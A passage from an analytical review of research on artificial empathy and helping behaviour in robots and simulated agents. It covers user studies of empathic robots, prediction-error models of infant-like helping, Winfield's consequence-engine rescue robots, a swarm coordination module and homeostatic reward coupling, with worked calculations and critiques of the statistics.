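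where x is the activity of a unit that responds to a certain face, y is the activity of a unit for a certain internal state, m is the strength of the connection between them, and η sets the speed of learning. The connection grows only when both units are active together.

Suppose η = 0.1, each unit is either on (1) or off (0), and the caregiver smiles ten times. The robot is in a pleasant state eight of those times and in an unpleasant state that the caregiver has misread the other two. The connection from the smile to the pleasant state grows to 0.8, and the connection to the unpleasant state grows to 0.2. From then on, a smile will mostly evoke the pleasant state, even though the caregiver sometimes misread the robot and nobody told it what a smile means.

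After training, a person's expression alone evoked the associated state in the robot, which then showed that state on its own face. When someone looked sad, the robot showed sadness too, because seeing a sad face now changed the same variables as bad events that happened to the robot itself.

The robot learned to map other people's faces to its own states. The designers gave it almost everything else, including the space of possible states, how outside events move the robot within that space, the expression for each state, and the learning rule. The caregiver supplied the mirroring. Watanabe and colleagues call the result a sympathetic response, but in the terms used here it is closer to emotional contagion, because the mechanism neither marks the sadness as the other person's nor gives the robot a reason to make that person feel better.

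The mapping also depends on how the caregiver responds to the robot. If a caregiver smiled whenever the robot was in an unpleasant state, the robot would learn by the same rule to associate smiles with distress, and would later look miserable whenever a visitor smiled at it. A hand-written table of expressions doesn't have this weakness, but the learned mapping can adjust to a caregiver whose sad face differs from the textbook example.

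Lim later built a similar robot with Hiroshi Okuno. It had physical states of its own and an artificial version of the insula, a brain region thought to connect the body's condition with emotion. Human caregivers taught it by expressing praise, prohibition, comfort and a wish for attention. Lim and Yalçin call this only a basic version and say that more complete emotional development would require far more learning from the ground up.

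### What users report

Leite and colleagues studied whether children would stay interested in an empathic robot, the iCat, once the novelty had worn off. The participants were 16 pupils aged eight and nine at a Portuguese elementary school, all of whom had taken chess lessons since first grade. Each child played one chess exercise a week against the iCat for five weeks, usually for about 20 minutes, and filled in questionnaires after the first and last sessions.

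The children's ratings of engagement, helpfulness and the robot's social presence stayed about the same. In an earlier long-term study of an iCat without the empathic model, scores had fallen on several of these measures. On a scale from 0 to 3, the children gave "iCat cares about me" an average of 2.75, and all 16 gave "I can count on iCat" a 3. An American sample of 416 children (average age about 13) had averaged 2.27 and 2.51 on the matching questions about their friends and classmates.

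These impressive numbers are weak evidence. Every child played with the same version of the robot, so the only comparison is with a different group in an earlier study. Leite and colleagues inferred from overlapping confidence intervals that ratings had not changed, but with 16 children the intervals can overlap even if ratings really declined. The researchers also warn that children tend to give answers that please adults, particularly at school.

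In interviews, the children ranked praise first and practical help last among four kinds of support. Practical help included deliberately bad moves, which weakened the robot's own position to help the child, but some children took them for mistakes. One said, "He let me capture his Queen, and I didn't understand why!" If the iCat had been trained to maximise its ratings, it would probably have learned to give more praise and make fewer deliberately bad moves.

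Larger and better-controlled studies have found less favorable results. In *Reflecting the Self*, Besser, Zeigler-Hill and Mazuz (2026) randomly assigned 527 older adults to watch one of two videos, each just over a minute long, in which a robot called Novi helps someone about their age make tea. In one video, Novi speaks gently, makes eye contact and remarks that the person's hands are trembling. In the other, it speaks in a flat voice and asks what type of tea to prepare. Six therapists and other professionals rated Novi's expressed empathy at 88 out of 100 in the first video and 48 in the second.

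Participants who saw the warm version liked the robot more, found it more humanlike and felt more acknowledged by it. They did not consider it more intelligent or safer, and they were no more willing to use it. When the researchers controlled for how acknowledged viewers felt and for their narcissistic traits, the cold robot scored higher on perceived intelligence, safety and willingness to use. People who scored high on narcissistic rivalry, a defensive and antagonistic trait, felt less acknowledged by the warm robot in particular. Some of them may have found Novi's kindness condescending, such as its comment about trembling hands.

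Darwesh, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs*, tested whether live conversation with an empathic machine makes people kinder to someone else. Sixty participants read a story Batson had developed for his research on altruism, about Katie Banks, a young woman with family and money troubles. They then talked about Katie with either Pepper, a humanoid robot, or a voice chatbot. GPT-4o ran both, with instructions to be either empathetic or neutral. Afterwards, participants stated how many hours they would volunteer to stuff envelopes for Katie's fundraiser.

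| Agent | Instructed tone | Mean hours offered | Mean perceived-empathy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pepper | empathetic | 3.4 | 25.3 |
| Pepper | neutral | 4.0 | 25.7 |
| Chatbot | empathetic | 4.6 | 24.1 |
| Chatbot | neutral | 3.0 | 24.8 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The paper's analysis of the hours reports degrees of freedom (3 and 26) that fit 30 participants, not 60. Recalculating from the published means and standard deviations, with 15 people in each group, gives an F of about 0.96, below the roughly 2.8 needed for significance. The conclusion therefore holds, although with groups of 15, the study could detect only large effects.

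The last column of the table may explain the other results. People found the neutral agents at least as empathic as the empathetic ones, so the instructions apparently made no noticeable difference. Darwesh and colleagues suggest that the cues were too subtle. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether displayed empathy makes people more generous, but it does show that a robot told to be empathetic won't necessarily come across that way.

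Adapting to the individual user seems to work better. In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, 31 of 40 participants preferred a robot whose apology matched their estimated emotion to one with a fixed apology, a split expected by chance less than once in a thousand times. *The Effect of Empathic Expression Levels in Virtual Human Interaction* (2025) compared three virtual humans: one neutral, one with empathic dialogue, and one that also adjusted its facial expression to the user's. Adjusting the face raised ratings of affective empathy, but ratings of cognitive empathy did not differ significantly. Similarly, Lim and Yalçin report that facial expressions were enough to make M-Path, an earlier virtual character, seem to share a feeling, and that words added little.

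Leite and colleagues describe an experiment by Henriette Cramer's group in which people watched a four-minute video of an actor playing a cooperative game with an iCat robot. Viewers trusted the robot less when its emotional reactions did not fit the situation.

### What a high rating leaves open

Nearly all these studies measure people's opinions of the robot. *Evaluating human perceptions of android robot facial expressions* measured empathy by asking people to rate the statement "The robot empathized with my feelings" from 1 to 4 after a demonstration of about four minutes. The volunteering hours in Darwesh and colleagues' experiment measured the participants' willingness to help Katie rather than anything Pepper would do. Park and Whang, who included 12 robot studies in their review, knew of no existing measure of a robot's own capacity for empathy.

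Ratings can show that a display works. They say very little about w, the weight that a machine gives to the other's outcome. By Bayes' rule, a high rating changes the odds that the machine cares as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(high rating | w > 0) / P(high rating | w = 0).

People rate what they see and hear a robot do. If a caring robot and an indifferent one would be equally likely to produce a display, seeing it doesn't change the odds that the robot cares.

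A caring machine might produce better displays, since it would keep looking for signs of distress that a fixed routine misses, and the fraction would then be somewhat above 1. But designers refine these robots to please users, which makes an indifferent machine's displays increasingly similar to a caring one's. A high rating therefore becomes weaker evidence of care as designers optimise more directly for ratings.

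Besser and colleagues used AI video generators to make their videos of Novi, a robot that does not exist. This was a sensible way to hold everything except the robot's manner constant, and it answers the question they asked. But no camera watched the older adult's hands, and no software estimated an emotion or chose a response. Viewers still felt more acknowledged by the warm version, which means that people can feel recognised by a robot even when it has no means of recognising them.

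The iCat was a real robot that responded to the children, but its designers also aimed to create an impression. Leite and colleagues write that its memory of earlier games was meant to give children the feeling of "being cared for", and a rating of 2.75 out of 3 suggests that they succeeded. Finding out whether a robot will help a person in difficulty requires observing what it does when it can help.

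### Whether displayed empathy is enough

Some critics consider such displays deceptive however well they work. Lim and Yalçin note that people often regard faked emotion in one another as manipulative, and that the theorist Sherry Turkle has strongly opposed machines that put up an emotional façade. K. G. and Joseph (2025), in *The compassion illusion*, argue that users mistake a machine that recognizes their emotion for one that shares it. They fear that lonely people will settle for a companion that is always patient, see less of other people, and come to find human friends tiresome by comparison. They also object that a machine can express concern without taking on the responsibility that normally comes with it.

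K. G. and Joseph's article is an opinion piece, and its predictions about human relationships go well beyond the evidence it cites. They do accept that chatbots can reduce loneliness and offer support where therapists are scarce. They want chatbots to make clear that their empathy is simulated, and sometimes to suggest that the user talk to a friend or counsellor.

The usual reply is that a robot needs only as much empathy as its job requires. Park and Whang define a robot's empathy as recognising a person's state and responding with the purpose of "eliciting a positive perception". By this definition, a user's rating is the right thing to measure. Lim and Yalçin also find a functional definition useful for practical systems, and they doubt that anyone should build a robot that really feels empathy, because it might have to be able to suffer. It might then try to remove the causes of its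 suffering, including the unhappy people who come to it for comfort.

This reply is convincing for a chess companion. If a child enjoys the game and plays better, it does her little harm that the iCat doesn't care about her. The reply is less convincing when the robot's job is to look after someone, because the robot a person likes best may not be the one that does them the most good. An old man may prefer a robot that tells him he looks well to one that notices his swollen ankles and suggests calling the doctor. Most families would want the second robot, even though the first would do better under Park and Whang's definition.

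The functional defence also depends on whether people still feel better when they know that a robot's concern is simulated. If they do, the charge of deception is much weaker; otherwise, the robot was helping them only by misleading them. K. G. and Joseph cite an experiment in which people rated a supportive message as less sincere and less morally credible once they learned that an AI had written it, although the wording was identical. But a message that seems insincere can still be comforting, so this result doesn't show that the benefit disappears.

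Leite and colleagues ended their study by asking whether children should be told in advance that the robot's concern for them is not real. Researchers could partly answer this by telling half of the children and comparing, after five weeks, how much each group still wants to play and how the children feel after losing.

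## Robots designed or trained to help others

When a robot's job is to hand someone an object or keep them out of danger, researchers can count how often it succeeds, without asking anyone how caring it seemed. At Osaka University, Jimmy Baraglia, Yukie Nagai and Minoru Asada tried to produce helping behavior from a system that only predicts what people will do next. Alan Winfield, of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, programmed his robots with a rule that they must help. A Polish group enabled robots in a swarm to recognize one another's situation so that they could work better as a team.

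### Why infants help

The unrewarded helping that Warneken and Tomasello saw in 18-month-olds starts even earlier. At 14 months, many babies will hand an adult an object that the adult is trying and failing to reach. By 18 months, they will also open a cabinet for someone whose arms are full of books. Baraglia's doctoral dissertation, *Prediction Error Minimization for the Emergence of Prosocial Helping Behavior* (2016), sets out two explanations for this behavior.

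According to the emotion-sharing account, the infant comes to share the adult's distress and helps in order to relieve it. In the goal-alignment account, which does not involve feelings, the infant sees what the adult is trying to do, adopts the goal as if it were its own, and tries to achieve it.

Baraglia favours goal alignment, partly because 18-month-olds also help spheres with no human-like body to reach their goals, and a sphere seems to have no distress for them to share. A defender of emotion sharing might reply that a sphere that keeps failing can look upset. Some autistic children, who may find it harder to connect emotionally with others, also hand over out-of-reach objects almost as readily as other children.

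He also argues from timing, since infants begin to help while they are still poor at telling another's distress from their own, and many psychologists think concern for another's distress requires this ability. This argument is weaker, because other researchers have seen 12-month-olds try to comfort people in distress, which suggests that some form of concern comes before a clear sense of self and other.

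Goal alignment, the idea that infants adopt other people's goals, is also incomplete because it doesn't explain what motivates infants to act on those goals. Baraglia and his colleagues proposed that the motive is prediction error, the mismatch between what infants expect to happen and what they see. If an adult reaches for a ball but never grasps it, the infant's prediction fails, and the infant can correct the error by finishing the action.

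### From a stalled action to a helping one

Baraglia, Nagai and Asada built a working model of this idea in *Prediction Error Minimization for Emergence of Altruistic Behavior* (2014). The system first watches people complete actions and records them in a graph. Some nodes represent steps, such as "reach for" or "grasp", and others represent the objects each step requires. The system also counts how often one step follows another. In the dissertation's later version, the robot builds the graph from its own actions and uses it to interpret people's actions.

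When someone begins an action, the system looks up the current step and finds the most likely next one, considering only steps whose objects are present. It then waits. If the next step is late, the prediction error PE grows:

PE = P · (1 − e^(−n)) · (1 − e^(−(t − T))) when t > T, and PE = 0 before that.

P is the probability of the predicted step, and n is the number of times the system has observed that step. T is the usual duration of the current step in seconds, and t is how long it has lasted this time. The error, PE, is therefore large only if the predicted step is probable, the system has observed it enough times, and the current step has lasted longer than usual. Once PE passes 0.6, a threshold the researchers set by experiment, the system carries out the predicted step itself.

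Suppose the system has watched ten reaches for a ball, nine of which ended in a grasp, and a reach usually takes two seconds. A woman now reaches for a ball that is too far away. P is 0.9, and with n = 9 the middle term is almost 1. PE is zero for the first two seconds. Half a second later, it is 0.9 × (1 − e^(−0.5)), or about 0.35. It passes 0.6 when the grasp is about 1.1 seconds late, and the robot then grasps the ball.

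The robot is slower to help when it has less experience. If it had seen only one reach and one grasp, P would be 1, but n = 1 would keep the error below about 0.63, and the robot would wait three seconds past the usual time. If a mug stood beside the ball and the system rated the woman equally likely to want either, P would be 0.5. The error could then never reach 0.6, so the robot would do nothing however long she stretched.

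In *State Prediction for Development of Helping Behavior in Robots* (2015), Baraglia, Nagai and Asada use an example to explain why their first model so often failed to help. The system predicts "grasp the ball", and the robot grasps it. This eliminates the prediction error, but the woman the robot was meant to help still doesn't have the ball.

### How often the help worked

The 2014 tests used symbols for actions and objects, so the system did not have to recognise anything through a camera. Baraglia and his colleagues trained it on up to 14 actions involving balls, books, mugs, boxes and closets. They then showed it actions that stalled because an object was out of reach or something was in the way.

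| Training | Acted | Helped | Average delay before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 actions, once each | 9.5% | 0% | 10.4 s |
| 6 actions, twice each | 33.3% | 7.1% | 9.7 s |
| 8 actions, twice each | 45.2% | 11.9% | 6.8 s |
| 12 actions, three times each | 50.0% | 16.7% | 4.3 s |
| 14 actions, four times each | 54.8% | 19.0% | 3.6 s |

The published percentages are all consistent with a test set of 42 stalled actions. If the set was that size, the best-trained system acted on 23 of them and helped in 8, about a third of its attempts.

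More experience made the system quicker and more likely to act, but it didn't solve the problem with the ball. Baraglia and colleagues report that in 76.7% of the cases where the system acted without helping, it correctly predicted the person's next step and performed it, but a different action would have helped. In the other 23.3%, the prediction was wrong. As the system got better at predicting people, the first kind of failure rose from 60% of failures at the second level of training to 80% at the highest.

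The 2015 paper proposed predicting states of the world instead of actions. The robot would predict that the ball would end up touching the woman's hand, and would try to make this happen using any movement in its repertoire. It would still not represent her as a person, because the model treats her hand as one more object on the table. The paper gave only expected results.

Baraglia's dissertation tested the action-predicting model on a physical robot, the child-sized humanoid iCub. The robot sat at a table with a toy car, which it could push but not cover, and a marker, which it could cover but not push. It tried both actions on each object and remembered only those that changed something. Participants then reached for one of the objects as if to push or cover it, and stopped. Over ten trials, the robot completed the action 80% of the time with the car and every time with the marker, about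 five seconds after it recognised the reach. When someone reached for the marker as if to push it, the robot did nothing, since it had learned that pushing the marker had no effect.

These results are far better than the 19% of 2014, but the tasks were easier. Moving a car for someone has the same result whoever does it, but if the robot picks up a ball that a person wants to hold, the person still isn't holding it. Baraglia had also changed the rule for acting by dropping the experience term and setting the threshold at 60% of P instead of a fixed 0.6. The robot therefore acted whenever the next step was about 0.9 seconds late, however uncertain its prediction was. PE averaged only about 0.27 when the robot moved, which implies that P was around 0.44, so under the 2014 rule the robot would not have acted.

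In a further study, Baraglia used state prediction in a PR2, a two-armed robot that worked with a human partner to set out balls and bowls on a tray. Eighteen people worked with the robot under three conditions. In one, it waited to help until an expected step was overdue, as the theory of infant helping suggests. In another, it helped whenever it could. In the third, it helped only when the person said, "Robot, can you help me?"

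Thirteen of the 18 participants liked the proactive robot best, and 14 ranked the one that waited for a delay last. Some called the waiting robot "lazy" or "hesitant". For the proactive robot, Baraglia had replaced the error formula with a measure of how reliably the camera recognised each object, so its "prediction error", and therefore its help, no longer depended on whether anyone was having trouble. The proactive robot did two or three of the steps in each task, while the waiting robot did little more than the one step that only it could reach. The extra help didn't make the teams much faster, because people move objects far more quickly than a PR2 does.

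### Is finishing someone's action altruism?

Baraglia and his colleagues called the behaviour "altruistic" in 2014. In his dissertation, Baraglia uses the more accurate term "prosocial". He says there that the help is a by-product of reducing error, that the robot has no intention to help, and that the model offers no insight into caring.

The formula for PE includes none of the terms in the condition w·b > c, which are the benefit to the other (b), the weight on that benefit (w) and the cost to the helper (c). The system completes whatever goal it predicts. The robot would help a toddler reach a bottle of bleach just as it would help one reach a ball, provided it had seen people pick up bottles often enough. It would not help a man crying in a chair, because he has no unfinished action for it to complete.

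Such a system could still pass several of the tests for care described at the start of this report. It would help a stranger who could never repay it, with nobody watching and no reward. If it predicted states, it would also look for another way to get the ball to the woman when the usual way was blocked, and stop if someone else gave her the ball. But those tests don't distinguish an interest in what a person is trying to do from an interest in how the person fares. That requires cases where the two conflict, as with the bleach.

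The helping is also less clearly emergent than it seems. The system's objective does not refer to other people's welfare, and nobody rewarded it for helping. But the system could also get rid of a prediction error by looking away or changing its prediction. Baraglia and his colleagues separated training from testing, and during the test they gave the system only one response to a large error, which was to carry out the predicted step.

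In the ball example, suppose the system kept learning and watched five more reaches that ended without a grasp. Grasps would then have followed 9 of 15 reaches, so P would fall to 0.6 and the error could never pass the threshold. The system would have learned that reaching for the ball often fails, and it would stop helping the people who fail most often. Baraglia planned experiments in which the robot would interact with others while still learning, which could show whether it would keep helping.

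*Affordance-Based Altruistic Robotic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Imre, Oztop and colleagues, 2018) extended the approach and gave a reason why a brain might act on the error. It added affordances, the actions that an object's shape and size make possible, to narrow down what a person might be trying to do. The robot could also plan its own way to the goal instead of copying the person's next movement. In the paper's model, the same circuits that plan an agent's own movements also interpret other people's, and the predicted effect of someone else's action tends to become a goal for the observer. The prefrontal cortex normally blocks this in adults but does so much less in infants, so infants help almost automatically.

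If that is right, automatic helping should decline as inhibition matures, and adults who help would need some other motive. In Baraglia's model, the robot helps because it confuses self and other and treats the woman's goal as its own. The same confusion spoils the help, because the robot then achieves the goal for itself. In Asada's wider developmental theory, sympathy requires a clear distinction between self and other, and the failures of 2014 are a small practical example of why a helper needs one.

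### A written rule against harm

To address a safety problem, Winfield and his colleagues gave a small wheeled robot a "consequence engine", a simulation of the robot and its surroundings that runs inside the robot while it moves. The engine simulates what would happen after each action the robot could take next. A separate evaluator scores the results, and the robot's controller avoids actions with bad consequences. Winfield explains in Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* that what counts as "bad" depends on what the designers want the robot to do.

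In their first use of the engine, "bad" meant unsafe for the robot. The robot had to travel down a corridor where five simpler robots were moving. By predicting their paths, it kept them all outside its safety radius, though it took a slightly longer route. Winfield, Blum and Liu then changed the evaluation in *Towards an ethical robot* (2014) so that harm to another counted too, and the robot would sometimes compromise its own safety to prevent it. They took the rule from the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose first law forbids a robot to harm a human or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm.

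*Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) describes later trials with NAO robots, which are small humanoids. A second robot played the human. It walked towards a danger zone and could do nothing except avoid obstacles. The ethical robot was walking to a different destination. Its engine extended the second robot's path in a straight line and predicted that it led into danger. The engine also predicted that the second robot would stop to avoid a collision if the ethical robot crossed its path. The ethical robot left its route to block the way, then continued to its destination once the second robot had stopped. It intervened reliably over five trials.

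This rescue depends on a very simple model of the other. The engine assumes that the "human" is unaware of the danger and will keep its speed and direction unless something is in the way. A robot could instead run its whole engine as though it were the other, much as some trained networks use their own policy to predict another agent. In some trials, the ethical robot first called out "danger!" If the other answered that it had understood, the robot changed its model of the other from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and let it walk on.

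Unlike Baraglia's system, Winfield's robot has something like a positive w. It gives up progress towards its own goal to keep another agent from harm, and it would keep the toddler away from the bleach if someone had told it that bleach was dangerous. But its designers set the weight and listed the harms by hand. The robot also doesn't take into account what the other agent wants. Without the exchange of words, it would block a firefighter from entering a burning building just as it blocks someone who hasn't noticed the fire.

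Winfield and his colleagues then sent two "humans" towards danger at the same time, with the ethical robot midway between them and no rule for choosing. With the original wheeled robots, according to the magazine Elektor, it sometimes saved one, sometimes the other and occasionally both. In several runs, it went back and forth until it was too late to save either. In *On internal models, part 2*, Winfield (2014) shows one of these runs and remarks on the robot's "really great dithering". In the later trials with NAO robots, the ethical robot changed targets in three runs out of five, and Winfield calls it "pathologically indecisive".

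The dithering occurs because the engine re-evaluates everything about once a second and doesn't store its previous choice. When the two rescues score almost the same, a small shift in anyone's position can reverse their order, and each change of direction takes time. A small penalty for switching targets would probably fix this. The trials are therefore little guide to how machines should handle moral dilemmas, but they show that an agent can give others plenty of weight and still fail them because it controls its own actions poorly.

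A more serious weakness is that the weight is easy to change. Winfield reports that he and Dieter Vanderelst found it "surprisingly easy" to turn an ethical robot into a deceptive one that behaved competitively or aggressively towards the robot playing the human. Designers can keep the same machinery for predicting others and change which outcomes count as good. The weight, w, was zero in the corridor, positive in the rescues, and zero or negative in the competitive and aggressive versions.

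Winfield writes that the robots neither have nor model affective states, and that an ethicist might not accept them as ethical in any formal sense. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, he discusses the limited claim that such a robot can consider one morally relevant factor, the consequences of actions, without being able to choose the right action all things considered. In Elektor, he responded to the objection that a programmed robot cannot be ethical by saying that being programmed doesn't rule it out, but that people can choose whether to behave ethically while his robots are "hard-wired".

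### Empathy as teamwork

Siwek, Żywica and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of an Artificially Empathetic Robot Swarm*, used the word "empathy" for something closer to good coordination. Their simulated robots guard a grain warehouse against rats without a central controller. Each robot shows its situation, such as chasing a rat or needing help, on a strip of coloured lights that the others read with their cameras. The group considers emotional empathy of no significant use in swarms for now, and built only cognitive empathy.

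A robot describes its own state as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, for things such as battery level or distance from the goal. To judge how promising a state A is, it compares A with the m states in its memory and averages their rewards, weighting each by its similarity s to A:

r(A) = [s(A₁, A)·r(A₁) + … + s(Aₘ, A)·r(Aₘ)] / m.

When a neighbour signals its state B, the robot calculates r(B) from its own memory in the same way. If r(A) ≥ r(B), it continues what it is doing. Otherwise it goes to help.

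Suppose a patrolling robot remembers only two states: being close to a rat, with a reward of 1, and patrolling an empty aisle, with a reward of 0.2. Its own state has a similarity of 0.6 to the first and 0.9 to the second, so r(A) = (0.6 + 0.18)/2 = 0.39. Its neighbour is chasing a rat, and the neighbour's state has similarities of 0.9 and 0.6 to the same two states, so r(B) = (0.9 + 0.12)/2 = 0.51. Because r(B) is higher, the robot leaves its aisle to join the chase.

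The robot estimates another's situation from its own experience, which is a fair imitation of perspective-taking. But r(B) measures how much the neighbour's situation can contribute to catching rats, rather than how badly the neighbour is doing. All the robots work for the same goal, so helping requires no sacrifice of a robot's own interests, and there is no social dilemma in which a selfish robot could gain. When one robot helps another whose battery is running low, it does so because a rat might otherwise escape.

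The measured benefit of the empathy module was small. Siwek and colleagues ran each version ten times with five robots and ten times with ten, and recorded how long the swarm took to catch every rat. Five robots took 84.1 seconds on average without the module and 81.6 with it. Ten robots took 148.5 seconds on average without it and 137.3 with it. Single runs varied much more, from 58 to 116 seconds with five robots and from 88 to 205 with ten. The researchers describe the gain for the larger swarm as significant, but they also say that the simulator behaved too erratically for a reliable statistical comparison.

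Even a solid difference would be hard to attribute to empathy, because the robots in the control group did not signal their states to one another. In one recorded example, two robots without the module chase the same rat while another rat eats the grain. With the module, the second robot sees that its neighbour is already chasing a rat and looks for the other one. Any robot that received a signal saying which rat its neighbour was chasing might do the same. Testing whether comparing r(A) with r(B) adds anything would require a third group of robots that exchange the same signals but respond to them using a simple fixed rule.

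## Simulated agents whose internal states are linked

In a simulation, researchers can show an agent how hungry its partner is, make that hunger count towards the agent's own reward, do both, or do neither, while keeping everything else the same. Yoshida and Man did this in the experiments mentioned earlier and found that seeing a partner's need was not enough to make an agent help.

### Reward for staying near a set point

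Each homeostatic agent in these experiments has a drive D, which measures how far its energy has strayed from its set point. The agent earns reward by reducing its drive:

r = β(D_t − D_{t+1}),

where t is the time step and β is a constant that sets the scale. With β = 100, an agent whose drive falls from 0.25 to 0.16 earns 9 points, and it loses the same 9 if the drive climbs back. An agent that stays exactly at its set point earns nothing, however long it stays there.

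Homeostatic coupling changes only the drive:

D = D_self + w·D_partner.

Here w is the weight on the partner, as in the condition w·b > c. Yoshida and Man set it to 0.5, so a partner's hunger counts half as much as the agent's own.

### Seeing hunger and sharing it

The simplest task in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* imitates experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food, while the other, the Partner, has none and cannot act. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. High energy drops to Low with a probability of 10% at each step, and Low energy stays Low until the agent eats. At every step the Possessor either eats, which sets its own energy to High, or passes the food, which sets the Partner's energy to High. If either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row, the episode ends.

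Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor and trained each version 20 times.

| Condition | Observes the Partner's energy | Partner's drive counts towards reward |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | no |
| cognitive | yes | no |
| affective | no | yes |
| full | yes | yes |

In the "none" and "cognitive" conditions, the Possessor rarely passed food and episodes stayed short. In the "affective" and "full" conditions, it learned to keep both agents fed, and episodes became long. The affective Possessor could not see when its Partner was hungry, so it passed food often, whether or not the Partner needed it. The full Possessor passed food more selectively, when the Partner's energy was Low.

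In the second task, helping took several steps. The Partner sat at the left end of a row of five positions, and the food was at the right end. The Possessor had to fetch food, carry it across and hand it over. Energy was now a continuous number that fell by 0.003 per step and rose by 0.1 with each meal, and the drive was its squared distance from a set point of zero. One meal offsets about 33 steps of energy loss and crossing the row takes four moves, so a Possessor had ample time to feed both itself and the Partner. As in the first task, only coupled Possessors fed the Partner.

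Squaring the distance also made overfeeding harmful. A meal of 0.1 takes a Partner at the set point to +0.1 and raises its drive. The same meal lowers the drive only if the Partner's energy is below −0.05. This may be why the Partner's drive varied so much under affective coupling, where the Possessor fed it at widely varying energy levels.

In the third task, both agents moved around a two-dimensional field, and either could eat or share. An agent whose energy fell below −0.7 could no longer move and needed its partner to bring it food. Random accidents could also reduce an agent's energy to that level. Yoshida and Man describe a coupled agent that collected a food pellet, returned to its immobile partner and fed it, after which the partner could move again. Agents in the "none" and "cognitive" conditions did not learn to do this, even though they trained for 20 million steps, compared with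 25,000 in the first task.

### The food-sharing choice worked by hand

The published values for the first task can be used to check the effect of coupling. The drive in that task is −ln P, where P is 0.95 for High energy and 0.05 for Low, so the drive is about 0.05 at High and 3.00 at Low, a difference of 2.94. Yoshida and Man do not report the calculation below, which is derived from these values and covers only one step ahead.

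Suppose the Possessor's energy is High and the Partner's is Low. If the Possessor eats, it is sure to stay High, but the Partner stays Low. If it passes the food, the Partner becomes High, but the Possessor has a 10% chance of dropping to Low. The Possessor's expected drive is then 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 3.00, or about 0.35.

| Action | Possessor's expected drive | Partner's drive | Total, w = 0 | Total, w = 0.5 |
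|---|---|---|---|---|
| eat | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.05 | 1.55 |
| pass | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

A lower total is better, so the selfish Possessor eats and the coupled one passes. In the earlier notation, the benefit b is 2.94 and the cost c is a tenth of that, so passing is better once w exceeds 0.1. The preferred-state probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 cancel out, so this threshold equals the chance of losing energy. If that chance were 30%, w would have to exceed 0.3.

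When both agents are Low, either would gain 2.94 from the food, so the Possessor should pass it only if w is greater than 1. At w = 0.5, it should feed itself first and then its Partner.

The same arithmetic suggests why a Possessor that can't see its Partner is so generous. Suppose its own energy is High and it has just fed the Partner. On the next turn the Partner is probably still High, so eating is better than passing, and it remains slightly better on the turn after that. By the third turn, the chance that the Partner has become hungry is high enough that passing is better. The Possessor would therefore pass food about every third turn, although a well-fed Partner loses its energy only once in ten turns on average.

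### Reading a partner's expression

In these tasks, the program copied the Partner's energy directly into the Possessor's observations or drive. Animals have to infer one another's states from outward signs, so *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* also tests agents that must infer the Partner's state from an expression.

A small fixed neural network turned each agent's energy into an "expression" of five numbers that both agents could observe. Its weights were random but identical for the two agents, much as members of one species make similar faces when in pain. The Possessor trained a second network, the decoder, to recover its own energy from its own expression, checking each guess against its actual energy. It then applied the decoder to the Partner's expression and used the result to estimate the Partner's drive.

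The table gives the average number of steps both agents survived in the five-position task, with 95% confidence intervals. An agent could observe the Partner's expression either raw or decoded into an energy level.

| Possessor | Decoder trained | Decoder untrained |
|---|---|---|
| observes raw expression | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| observes decoded energy | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| coupled only | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
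| coupled, observes raw expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| coupled, observes decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

An unfed Partner that starts at its set point runs out of energy after about 333 steps (1/0.003). The observing Possessors' averages are close to that number, which suggests they gave their Partners almost no food. Coupling raised survival at least sixfold when the decoder was trained. Adding observation seems to have helped further, but the intervals for 2,147 and 2,812 overlap.

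In the right-hand column, coupled agents that used a decoder with random weights kept their Partners alive several times longer than observation alone did. This is puzzling because such a decoder has not learned which expressions mean hunger. Yoshida and Man did not expect the result and do not explain it. They saw nothing similar in the first task and suspect that continuous energy levels play a part.

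One possibility is that a random decoder's output sometimes moves further from zero as the Partner gets hungrier. The Possessor would then "feel" something that food relieves, even though the decoded values are wrong. With other random weights, the output would move closer to zero as hunger increased, and the Partner would starve. An interval of ±802 from 20 runs implies a standard deviation of roughly 1,700 steps, which is larger than the average itself, so the runs probably divided into successes and failures. In the first task, passing food carries a 10% risk of going hungry, and an accidental signal may have been too weak to outweigh that risk. Yoshida and Man could test this explanation by checking whether each random decoder's output moves further from zero as hunger increases.

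The trained decoder works only because both agents produce expressions in exactly the same way. A Possessor would misread a Partner whose face worked differently, and a person's face works very differently from a robot's.

### Why observation alone was bound to fail

The conclusion that observation is not enough holds for Yoshida and Man's agents, but the tasks could hardly have produced any other result. In the food-sharing task, eating is always the best action for a Possessor that counts only its own drive, as Yoshida and Man showed before running the simulation. Passing the food exposes the Possessor to hunger, and the Partner can't do anything in return. The Possessor can see the Partner's energy, but that energy doesn't affect its reward, so an agent that learned to help would have learned a worse policy by its own measure. The five-position task has the same structure, since the Partner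 there can't repay a meal either.

Ending the episode when the Partner starves does not give a selfish Possessor a reason to help. Reward comes from changes in drive, so a Possessor that is already well fed gains almost nothing from living longer.

In the two-dimensional field, either agent may someday need rescuing. Both run the same network, so an agent that learned to rescue others would have a partner that did so too. This makes the field look like a stronger test, but the chance of an accident is only 0.0005 per step, and the agents discount future reward by 1% per step. Rescue after an agent's next accident therefore carries about 5% of the weight it would have if the accident happened immediately.

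A second rule makes a rescuer even less likely to benefit from reviving its partner. According to the published description, accidents happen only while both agents can move, so a healthy agent is safe from them until it revives its immobile partner. Even if the partner always returned the favour, an accident followed by a rescue would be worse than no accident. A competent selfish agent therefore does better to leave its partner immobile, though a clumsy one that often let its own energy run down might still benefit from having a rescuer nearby.

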